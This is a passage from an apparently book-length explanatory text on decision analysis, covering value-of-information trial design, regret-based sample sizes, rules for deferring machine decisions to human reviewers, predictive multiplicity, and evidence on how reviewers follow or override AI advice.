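|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 33.1 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 19.5 |

Three runs are best. The same reasoning applies to the number of patients in a trial. In *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025) put the best sample size at the point where the expected benefit of recruiting one more patient equals the cost.

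A small study can be worthless even when a larger one is worth running. If the probability of harm starts at 0.05, one alarm raises it only to 0.19, still below the switching point of 0.27. The hospitals would choose full rollout whatever the result, so a single run is worth nothing. Two alarms would raise the probability to 0.52, which is above the switching point, so two runs are worth about 3.4.

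### Why statistical significance is a different target

Researchers usually enroll enough patients for a trial to probably detect a difference of a certain size between treatments. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing one that does. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski objects that the theory doesn't justify these percentages, and that they don't account for how much patients lose from each kind of mistake. The usual theory also covers only two treatments at a time.

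Manski's example is an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported that they had observed no benefit. But the plausible range ran from 17 percentage points fewer deaths to 6 points more, so a doctor with no good alternative could reasonably have read the result as weak evidence in favour of the drugs. (The much larger British RECOVERY trial later found that they did not reduce deaths. That settled the question, but the small trial could not have done so.)

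A significance test can also mislead in the other direction. With enough patients, a trial can establish that one treatment is better by an amount too small for anyone to care about. The result matters to a decision only if it could push an estimate past a switching point.

### A cancer drug with an unfinished trial

An analyst must first find the assumption most worth studying. For the aneurysm repair described in the previous section, Ciani and colleagues traced 92 percent of the value of perfect information to uncertainty about deaths around the time of the operation. They ruled out a long and expensive trial because too few patients would benefit.

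Vervaart carried out the whole calculation for pembrolizumab plus axitinib, a pair of kidney cancer drugs that NICE had assessed. The trial compared them with an older drug, sunitinib, in 861 patients. After a median follow-up of 12.8 months, only 156 patients had died, so the long-term effect on survival was very uncertain. Data collection on how soon the cancer progressed had already ended, so the analysis concentrated on survival. The number of patients was also fixed, so the only remaining choice was how many more months to follow them.

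Vervaart drew 5,000 sets of plausible assumptions and simulated further follow-up of between 3 and 60 months for each. A regression estimated the updated payoffs from the number of deaths and the total follow-up time, because rerunning the full model for every simulated trial would have been very slow. The manufacturer was paying for the trial, so the only direct cost to the health service was £100,000 for a second appraisal. About 277 new patients a month could benefit over 90 months.

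Longer follow-up gives better information but leaves fewer future patients who can benefit from it. The best plan was to approve the drugs at once and reappraise them after another 18 months of follow-up, before the trial's planned end at 31 months.

The assumptions behind immediate approval matter more here than the recommended follow-up. The drugs were poor value at the list price, so Vervaart assumed a price just low enough to make them good value. Vervaart also assumed that the health service would certainly withdraw the drugs if the results were bad, and that practice would change within 12 months of the end of follow-up. If withdrawal took six months longer, it was better to hold back approval until the results arrived. European health services have rarely withdrawn devices after conditional approval, so the assumption about delay seems the first to check. If the price fell by half,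 approving the drugs was the best choice even if nobody could reverse the decision.

Before a trial starts, researchers can also choose its size. Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, compared 24 possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off after a weight-loss course. A small early study had found a difference of 3.9 kg after six months, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The trials had 500 or 2,000 participants, lasted one or two years, recruited from one of five kinds of course or from all five, and cost between £1.5 million and £2.6 million.

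Twelve of the 24 trial designs were worth more than they cost, and the best was the largest and longest, with participants from every kind of course. None of the twelve was restricted to people leaving diabetes remission, digital or specialist courses. The number of people affected probably explains much of this. Only about 960 people a year finish the diabetes remission course, compared with about 90,000 for all the courses together, and a trial costs the same however many people its result will affect. The designs' estimated values depend heavily on four experts' judgements of how long the programme's effect would last.

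### Designing a study without agreed probabilities

All these calculations start from probabilities. Managers who put the probability of harm at 0.05 will see no point in a single safety test, while those who put it at 0.3 will value it at 23. People who hold the expected-value view must settle or average over that disagreement before they can say what the test is worth.

A cautious decision-maker can instead choose the study that makes the largest regret as small as possible. Suppose the hospitals plan to install the software everywhere if the safety test raises no alarm and to drop it otherwise. If the software works well, a false alarm has a 20 percent chance of causing a regret of 100, for an average regret of 20. If it works weakly, the average regret is 4. If it does harm, the test has a 10 percent chance of missing the harm, which would cause a regret of 150, for an average of 15.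 The largest of these averages is 20. Without a test, the hospitals could only reduce the largest regret to 60, by choosing the pilot. The time study would not reduce that 60 if the hospitals always pick one option after each result. This comparison requires the test's error rates but not a probability that the software does harm.

Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, applied this idea to the size of medical trials. They considered two treatments that each either succeed or fail, and asked how many patients a trial needs so that the average loss from choosing the wrong treatment never exceeds one percentage point of success. If doctors adopt whichever treatment did better, 145 patients per treatment are enough. If they keep the old treatment unless the new one is significantly better at the 5 percent level, the trial needs 3,488 per treatment.

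*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* explains the gap by looking at what happens with 145 patients per treatment.

According to that 2019 paper, the worst case for the significance test is a new treatment that is about 8 percentage points better. The test fails to detect that improvement about 60 percent of the time, so the average loss is about 5 points. The worst case for the simpler rule is a difference of about 3 points, where doctors choose the wrong treatment about 35 percent of the time, for an average loss of about 1 point.

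Designing a trial to limit regret can greatly reduce the number of patients it needs. A melanoma trial enrolled 1,939 patients to compare removing lymph nodes with monitoring them. Its designers accepted a 17 percent chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which is an average loss of 0.85 points. Manski reports that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the largest regret to that level, even after counting the swelling that surgery can cause.

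Trials this small have drawbacks. An average loss of one percentage point matters little for a rare disease, but among a million patients it means 10,000 fewer successes, so the acceptable regret should shrink as the number of patients grows. Such a trial, like a small pilot, would also usually miss a rare side effect.

On the good-enough view, the study should test the conditions that led to failure in the simulations. In the earlier example, most failures occurred when staff had less than two days of training and the hospitals shared a database, so the hospitals should test the software somewhere with both conditions. If they mainly doubt whether those conditions will occur, a survey of training hours may be enough, and it would cost much less than a pilot.

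On the stakes view, a study is useful if it can bring the whole plausible range to one side of a switching point. Suppose the board requires high confidence, and the range for the probability of harm is 0.05–0.40. If the safety test raises no alarm, the range falls to 0.007–0.08, and full rollout is best across all of it. If the test raises an alarm, the range becomes 0.19–0.75, which includes both switching points, so the board would have less agreement than before and should decide in advance what to do in that case.

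### Conditions and models that a study leaves out

The value of a study depends on whether harm could show up in it. Hospitals that volunteer for a pilot are often well staffed and keen on the software. If harm occurs only in short-staffed hospitals, a pilot among volunteers will go smoothly whether or not the software is safe.

A study like this can be worse than none. Suppose the hospitals believe that the safety test detects harm 90 percent of the time, but last year's records come from quiet wards and the true figure is 20 percent. That is the same as the false alarm rate, so the result contains no information about harm. If the hospitals still install the software whenever there is no alarm, they average 10, compared with 18.1 if they run the pilot without any test. Their plan beats the pilot only if the test detects harm at least 38 percent of the time.

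Manski and Tetenov show that if a trial leaves out 5 percent of the people who will later get the treatment, and nothing is known about how those people respond, they can't guarantee a loss below 5 percentage points, however many patients take part. Including difficult sites or frail patients is often a better use of money than recruiting more of the people who are easiest to reach.

Missing models are harder to deal with. If no listed model has faults spreading between hospitals, a study that could detect spreading faults will have a calculated value of zero, so analysts will never choose it. They can let critics add models, as suggested earlier, and record all harms during a study, including kinds that no model predicted. Neither step gives the value of testing for models that are still missing, so when the list is short, a low calculated value is a weak reason to stop looking.

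### Fixing the rules before the data arrive

The board should write down in advance what it will measure, when it will look at the results, and which results will lead it to stop, continue or expand. Otherwise, people who want a particular answer can keep testing until they get it. If the software is harmful, a single safety test has a 10 percent chance of missing the harm. A manager who can run the test up to four times and report only the first run that finds no harm has a 34 percent chance of getting such a result. Reporting every run prevents this, because the board can then also consider the runs that detected harm.

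A rule fixed in advance can still respond to the data. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3 and each run costs 4. If the first run is clear, the hospitals install the software everywhere. A second run could not change that choice, since an alarm would raise the probability of harm only to 0.19. If the first run raises an alarm, they run the test again, install the software if the second run is clear, and drop it otherwise. Before testing costs, this rule is worth 28.6, exactly as much as always running the test twice, but it costs 5.6 on average instead of 8. Its net benefit is 23, higher than for any fixed number of runs.

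*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for medical trials. At each planned analysis, the researchers calculate the net benefit of recruiting the next group of patients, including what the public gains or loses in the meantime, and continue only if that benefit exceeds a threshold set beforehand.

The example compares two ways of protecting babies in Australia from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious lung infections. Giving the baby protective antibodies costs A$590 and is assumed to be current practice, while vaccinating the mother costs A$330. At the assumed value of avoiding a medical visit, vaccination is the better choice unless the share of babies needing a visit is at least 5 percentage points higher than with antibodies. The trial could recruit up to 2,000 mothers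 and babies, and its first stage had an expected net benefit of about A$120 million.

Dymock and colleagues then simulated the trial. In one run, the true share of babies needing care was 2 points higher with the vaccine. The rule stopped recruitment at the first analysis, after 1,000 pairs, because the vaccine already looked like the better choice and each further year of research would have delayed the switch to it. In another run, the true difference was 8 points and the trial recruited everyone. Over 10,000 simulations of each case, the rule led to the better choice 97 percent of the time when the difference was 2 points and 93.5 percent when it was 8.

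The rule looks only one stage ahead, so it could stop a trial when the next group of patients alone would not change the decision but the next two groups together might, as with the single safety test at a probability of 0.05. Looking two stages ahead led to the same decisions in the simulated trials, but took about three days of computing instead of a few seconds. A quicker check is to calculate the value of perfect information before stopping. If that value is less than the cost of continuing, no larger study would be worthwhile either.

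## When a person should review a fragile recommendation

When no further study is worth doing, people often suggest that a senior person review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Review is an option like any other. It takes time, and the reviewer can be wrong.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule in 1970 for when such a machine should decline to decide. The rule gave every declined case the same penalty. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states a later form that also counts the reviewer's mistakes.

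Suppose a system handles many cases, and someone has to choose for each one whether the system decides alone or a person reviews it. An automatic decision costs whatever its errors cost on average. A reviewed decision costs the review itself plus whatever the reviewer's errors cost. The total over all cases is a sum with one term per case, so choosing the smaller term each time gives the smallest total. The rule is therefore to send a case to review when

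expected loss of deciding automatically ≥ cost of review + reviewer's expected loss.

In symbols, with ℓ for the loss, Y for the true answer, h(x) for the system's decision on case x, e(x) for the reviewer's and c for the cost of a review,

E[ℓ(Y, h(x)) − ℓ(Y, e(x)) | x] ≥ c.

Suppose there are two possible answers, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the reviewer never errs. If a review adds a loss of 0.2, the system should refer a case when its probability for either answer lies between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this decision doesn't require the exact probability, only which side of each cut-off it falls on. The same is true of the switching points in the rollout example.

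The cut-offs stay the same if a review carries a penalty of 0.05 and the reviewer is wrong 15 percent of the time, since the two still add up to 0.2. If the reviewer is wrong 45 percent of the time, the total rises to 0.5 and review gains nothing, because a system choosing between two answers should never be wrong more than half the time.

Reviewers also find some cases harder than others. Suppose the system is 60 percent sure of its answer in one case, where a person would be right 55 percent of the time. In another case, the system is 80 percent sure and a person would be right 99 percent of the time. Only the second case should go to a person, although the system is more confident about it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the decision should weigh the cost of review against how much more likely the person is to be right than the system. Referring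 the cases the system is least sure of works only if people do reasonably well on them.

### A reviewer without the missing information

In the rollout example, the fragile recommendation is full rollout, which has an average regret of 15, compared with 45 for the pilot. Suppose a review takes 4 units of staff time. The board can compare several reviewers using regret as the loss.

| Reviewer | Average regret after review | Regret plus cost |
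|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Approves every recommendation | 15 | 19 |
| Has the same file as the analysts and picks the pilot half the time | 30 | 34 |
| Has used the software elsewhere and is right nine times in ten about whether it does harm | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Knows which model is true | 0 | 4 |

The reviewer in the third row may be very able and still makes matters worse. The recommendation depends on whether the software does harm, and nothing in the file answers that. All this reviewer can do is react to the possible loss of 150, which the analysts had already counted. A former user of the software reduces the total because they know something the analysts don't. (If the former user raised false alarms 20 percent of the time instead of 10, the total would be 15.9, and the review would no longer be worth its cost.)

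A board that holds the cautious view or the stakes view may still prefer the pilot, but it can choose that without paying for a review. The board could also supply the missing information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the rule to choose a reviewer and a piece of information together, by adding the information's price to each pair's expected loss. For the hospitals, a cheap reviewer with another hospital's incident log might do better than an expensive one without it.

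### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Courts, banks and clinics use models to make or support thousands of decisions about individuals, and models that are about equally accurate overall can give the same person different predictions. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. They measure it in two ways, both using the most accurate model and all those whose error rate is within a set tolerance of it.

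- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of the competing models would change.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one competing model replaced the original.

In the paper's small illustration, four models classify 100 cases and each gets 75 right. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. At least one model disagrees with the others on every case, so the ambiguity is 100 percent. Accuracy limits discrepancy because, with only two possible answers, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The discrepancy can therefore be at most twice the original model's error rate plus the tolerance.

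Marx and colleagues then used records of American defendants to predict who would reoffend. Switching to a model only 1 percent less accurate than the best changed the predictions for more than 17 percent of people, and the predictions for 44 percent depended on which of these models was used. Even models that give everyone the same yes-or-no prediction can assign a person different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of a person with a risk of 9.3 percent under one model and 40.0 percent under another.

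Disagreement between models can be milder. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied the risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained 78 alternative models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on 91 percent of people. All 78 agreed on about 70 percent, and most of the other 30 percent were close to the threshold between the two predictions.

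One proposal is to decide automatically only when the models agree and to refer all other cases to a person. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tested this on five kinds of medical image in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. In the main experiments, they trained 50 copies of each model that differed only in the random starting values of one layer. The copies' accuracy differed by up to 16 percent, but for nearly every copy, the test set was too small to show that it was really better than the others. The share of images on which the copies disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent for one blood cell model to 50 percent for one breast ultrasound model.

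The researchers then combined two, five or ten copies and accepted a diagnosis only if all of them gave it. The accepted diagnoses were more often right, and in most cases a second group of copies was more likely to give the same ones, but fewer patients got an automatic diagnosis. Every copy misdiagnosed some chest X-rays in the same way, so requiring agreement did not catch those errors. Lockfisch and colleagues also did not test whether doctors would do better on the images the models disagreed about. By Chow's rule, the proposal depends on whether they would, and they might not, because an image that 50 models disagree about may also be too blurred for a radiologist to read reliably.

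Singh and Castillo prefer a rule that needs no reviewer and gives each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, because they think the law should resolve doubt in favour of the person who would be punished. Compared with a single model of the same kind, the rule lowered the share of people wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 percent but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent. Accuracy barely changed (70.0 to 70.6 percent) when reoffenders and non-reoffenders were weighted equally. The rule mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other, so whether to use it depends on which error is worse.

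*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes that developers at least tell the organisations using a model about such conflicts, so that those organisations can judge whether its output for a particular person is reliable enough.

### Machine decisions that change when the request is rewritten

A single model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) studied decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They tested four of these and three ordinary language models on classifying rows of data, checking claims against a table and spotting anomalies. They then repeated each request in different forms with the same content, for example with the columns in another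 order or the row written out as sentences.

Zhang and colleagues call a decision fragile if at least one rewrite of the table flips it. This test is looser than the one in earlier sections because it ignores how much the flip matters. Between 32 and 43 percent of row classifications were fragile, depending on the model. The flips fell on borderline rows, where the models were right about as often as wrong, so overall accuracy often changed little. Someone who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the fragility.

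The decision models' probabilities predicted well which decisions would flip. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, at most 5 percent were fragile, except for one model on one task, where 15.5 percent were. In row classification, a randomly chosen decision that flipped had lower confidence than a randomly chosen one that did not 82 to 87 percent of the time.

The researchers used this to reduce the number of extra requests. They sent rows again in four other formats and combined the five answers. Repeating every row raised the accuracy score by 2.0 to 6.4 points for six of the seven models, but took four extra requests per row. Repeating only the least confident quarter took an average of one extra request per row and kept 79 to 89 percent of the gain for the decision models, compared with 23 to 44 percent when the researchers picked the rows at random. However, most of the gain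 came from moving away from a poor original format, and using the best other format for every row did about as well.

Confidence was much worse at finding errors than at finding flips, and this result matters more for human review. In row classification, a wrong decision had lower confidence than a right one in only 59 to 74 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Decisions that were wrong under every rewrite made up 17 to 23 percent of the total in row classification and anomaly detection, and 4 to 5 percent in checking claims. No stability test can find these errors. Chow's rule requires the expected loss, so a system that refers only fragile decisions is using fragility in place of expected loss, and it misses many errors.

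Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, changed only the order in which ten decision models read the options. The share of hard knowledge questions a model got right in every order was 13.5 to 64.2 percent lower than its average accuracy. Longer lists widened this gap. For one commercial model, it was 2.2 percent with four options and 55.8 percent with 151.

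Errors also built up over several steps. In web tasks such as filling in a form, requiring success in every order left the most robust model with 88.8 percent of its average success at the first step and 53.8 percent by the fifth. Eight of the ten models kept less than half by the fifth step. Compounding explains nearly all of the most robust model's fall, since losing the same share at each of five steps would leave 55 percent. A person who reviews only the final result might therefore have to retrace several unstable choices to find the one that went wrong.

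When a recommendation depends on the order of the options, fixing the model takes less effort than having a person review its recommendations. Liu and colleagues changed a model to process each option on a separate branch, without information about the order. Applying this change to an already trained model removed the sensitivity to order but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Training a model this way from the start did not reduce accuracy. The model still makes mistakes, but they no longer depend on the order of the options, so reviewers can spend their time on other problems.

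### Adjusting authority in a simulation

Review need not be all or nothing. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a sliding scale for investment decisions, in which the final decision is

α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (recommendation of an established method).

The weight α falls when beliefs about the market are uncertain, are changing quickly or point to large losses, and rises as the evidence improves. The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on α. This arrangement resembles a staged rollout with triggers, except that authority can increase or decrease at every step.

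Dixon tested the policy in a simulation, with 500 runs for each type of AI. The table gives average growth per year.

| Simulated AI | Established method alone | AI alone | Adjusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoided nearly all of the damage from an AI that failed, but gave up 2.8 points a year when the AI was perfect. With three of four types of AI, it also scored higher than five simpler rules, but on a measure that rewards what the policy was built to optimise. On return relative to risk, it only tied for first with a rule that relies on the AI's confidence.

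A replay on real market data, using AI outputs that Dixon deliberately degraded, gave less encouraging results. As the evidence improved, the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the return relative to risk fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Shifting authority as intended therefore does not necessarily improve decisions. The simulation also had no human reviewers, so it cannot show how people would behave in that role.

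### Whether reviewers correct or merely approve

The most worrying evidence comes from mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested ratings. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did so 82.3 and 45.5 percent of the time. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

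The effort needed to override a recommendation also affects whether reviewers do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. So if approving a recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a written reason, reviewers will probably approve more often.

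People do not always follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares American military cadets with the general public. Participants identified an object themselves before seeing the AI's advice. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. The task differs too much from reading mammograms for a direct comparison, but committing to an answer first may have helped participants resist wrong advice.

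*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendation 70 percent of the time, and cites several other studies that found frequent overrides. Overriding helps only if the judge is right more often than the algorithm. In one experiment, people who saw an algorithm's predictions did better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. Another study found that some judges beat the algorithm. Like the former user of the scheduling software, they apparently used information the algorithm did not have.

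### What to show a reviewer

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which explaining the AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Giving people evidence they could check themselves worked better.

They built a tool on that principle for courts in Los Angeles, which rule on thousands of debt cases a year in which the defendant never responds. The tool checks each legal requirement and highlights the passage in the file that supports its finding. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the tool were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many documents. The students had more time than court staff do, so the researchers consider the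 test conservative, though busy staff might also check the highlighted passages less carefully.

*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes another design, in which reviewers complete their own assessment before they see the AI's, and the system then shows the two side by side. This should make reviewers less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but it takes as long as working without the AI, so it suits a small number of important cases.

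For a fragile recommendation, the reviewer also needs to know what would change it. A note to the hospitals' reviewer might read: "We recommend full rollout. The pilot has a better average if the probability of harm is above 0.27. Our estimate is 0.1, from ten installations. If the software does harm, full rollout loses 150 and the pilot loses 20. Do you know anything that bears on the probability of harm?" With this note, the analysts give the reviewer the switching point, the rival option and the possible losses, and ask for the information they lack. If they gave only the loss of 150, they would encourage the same blind caution as that of the reviewer who picks the pilot half the time. The court study tested highlighted evidence, not this kind of note, so an experiment is needed to find out whether the note helps.

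Reviewers must also be free to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases where the AI is known to be wrong and ensuring that an override does not count against them when managers measure how many cases they complete.

### Review everything, fragile cases, or fragile cases with high stakes

Reviewing only fragile cases would miss the errors that stay the same under every rewrite and the X-rays that every copy of a model got wrong, which is an argument for having a person review every decision. But reviewing everything leaves little time for each case. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a debt case and have to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment after human review, and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented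 judgment and another 10 percent should have led to a smaller award.

Some people would have a person review only fragile recommendations, because those decisions could easily have been different. Others would also consider the stakes, since many flips are between options that are almost equally good. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people overseeing an AI that graded exams mostly began by regrading every exam. Some then proposed concentrating on a subset, including exams where a few missing points would make a student fail, which are both fragile and important.

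An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and reviewers have 1,000 minutes. Of the 300 fragile decisions, 140 are wrong, and of the 700 stable ones, 200 are wrong. In a tenth of each group, an error causes a loss of 20, and in the rest it causes a loss of 1. Reviewers catch 20 percent of errors if they spend one minute on each case, 80 percent if they spend about three, and 90 percent if they spend ten.

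| Cases reviewed | Minutes per case | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1 | 197 |
| The 300 fragile ones | 3.3 | 325 |
| The 30 fragile ones with high stakes | 10 | 252 |
| All 100 with high stakes, fragile or not | 10 | 612 |

Reviewing fragile, high-stakes cases prevents the most loss per minute and uses only 300 of the 1,000 minutes. If reviewers use all 1,000 minutes, a policy that none of the three camps proposed is best, because more than half of the errors that cause large losses are in stable decisions. Reviewing everything would be best if reviewers could catch more than 62 percent of errors in one minute. The example leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Including them would count most heavily against reviewing everything.

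To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn, separately for fragile and stable decisions and with different amounts of time per case. There is little such evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

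A court or hospital could run the test by randomly assigning its own cases to the competing policies, giving each policy the same total reviewing time, and comparing the losses once the right answers were known. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the system would not be enough, since a reviewer can disagree and be wrong. Any organisation that reviews only selected cases should also have someone check a random sample of the rest, so that it can estimate how many stable errors it is missing.
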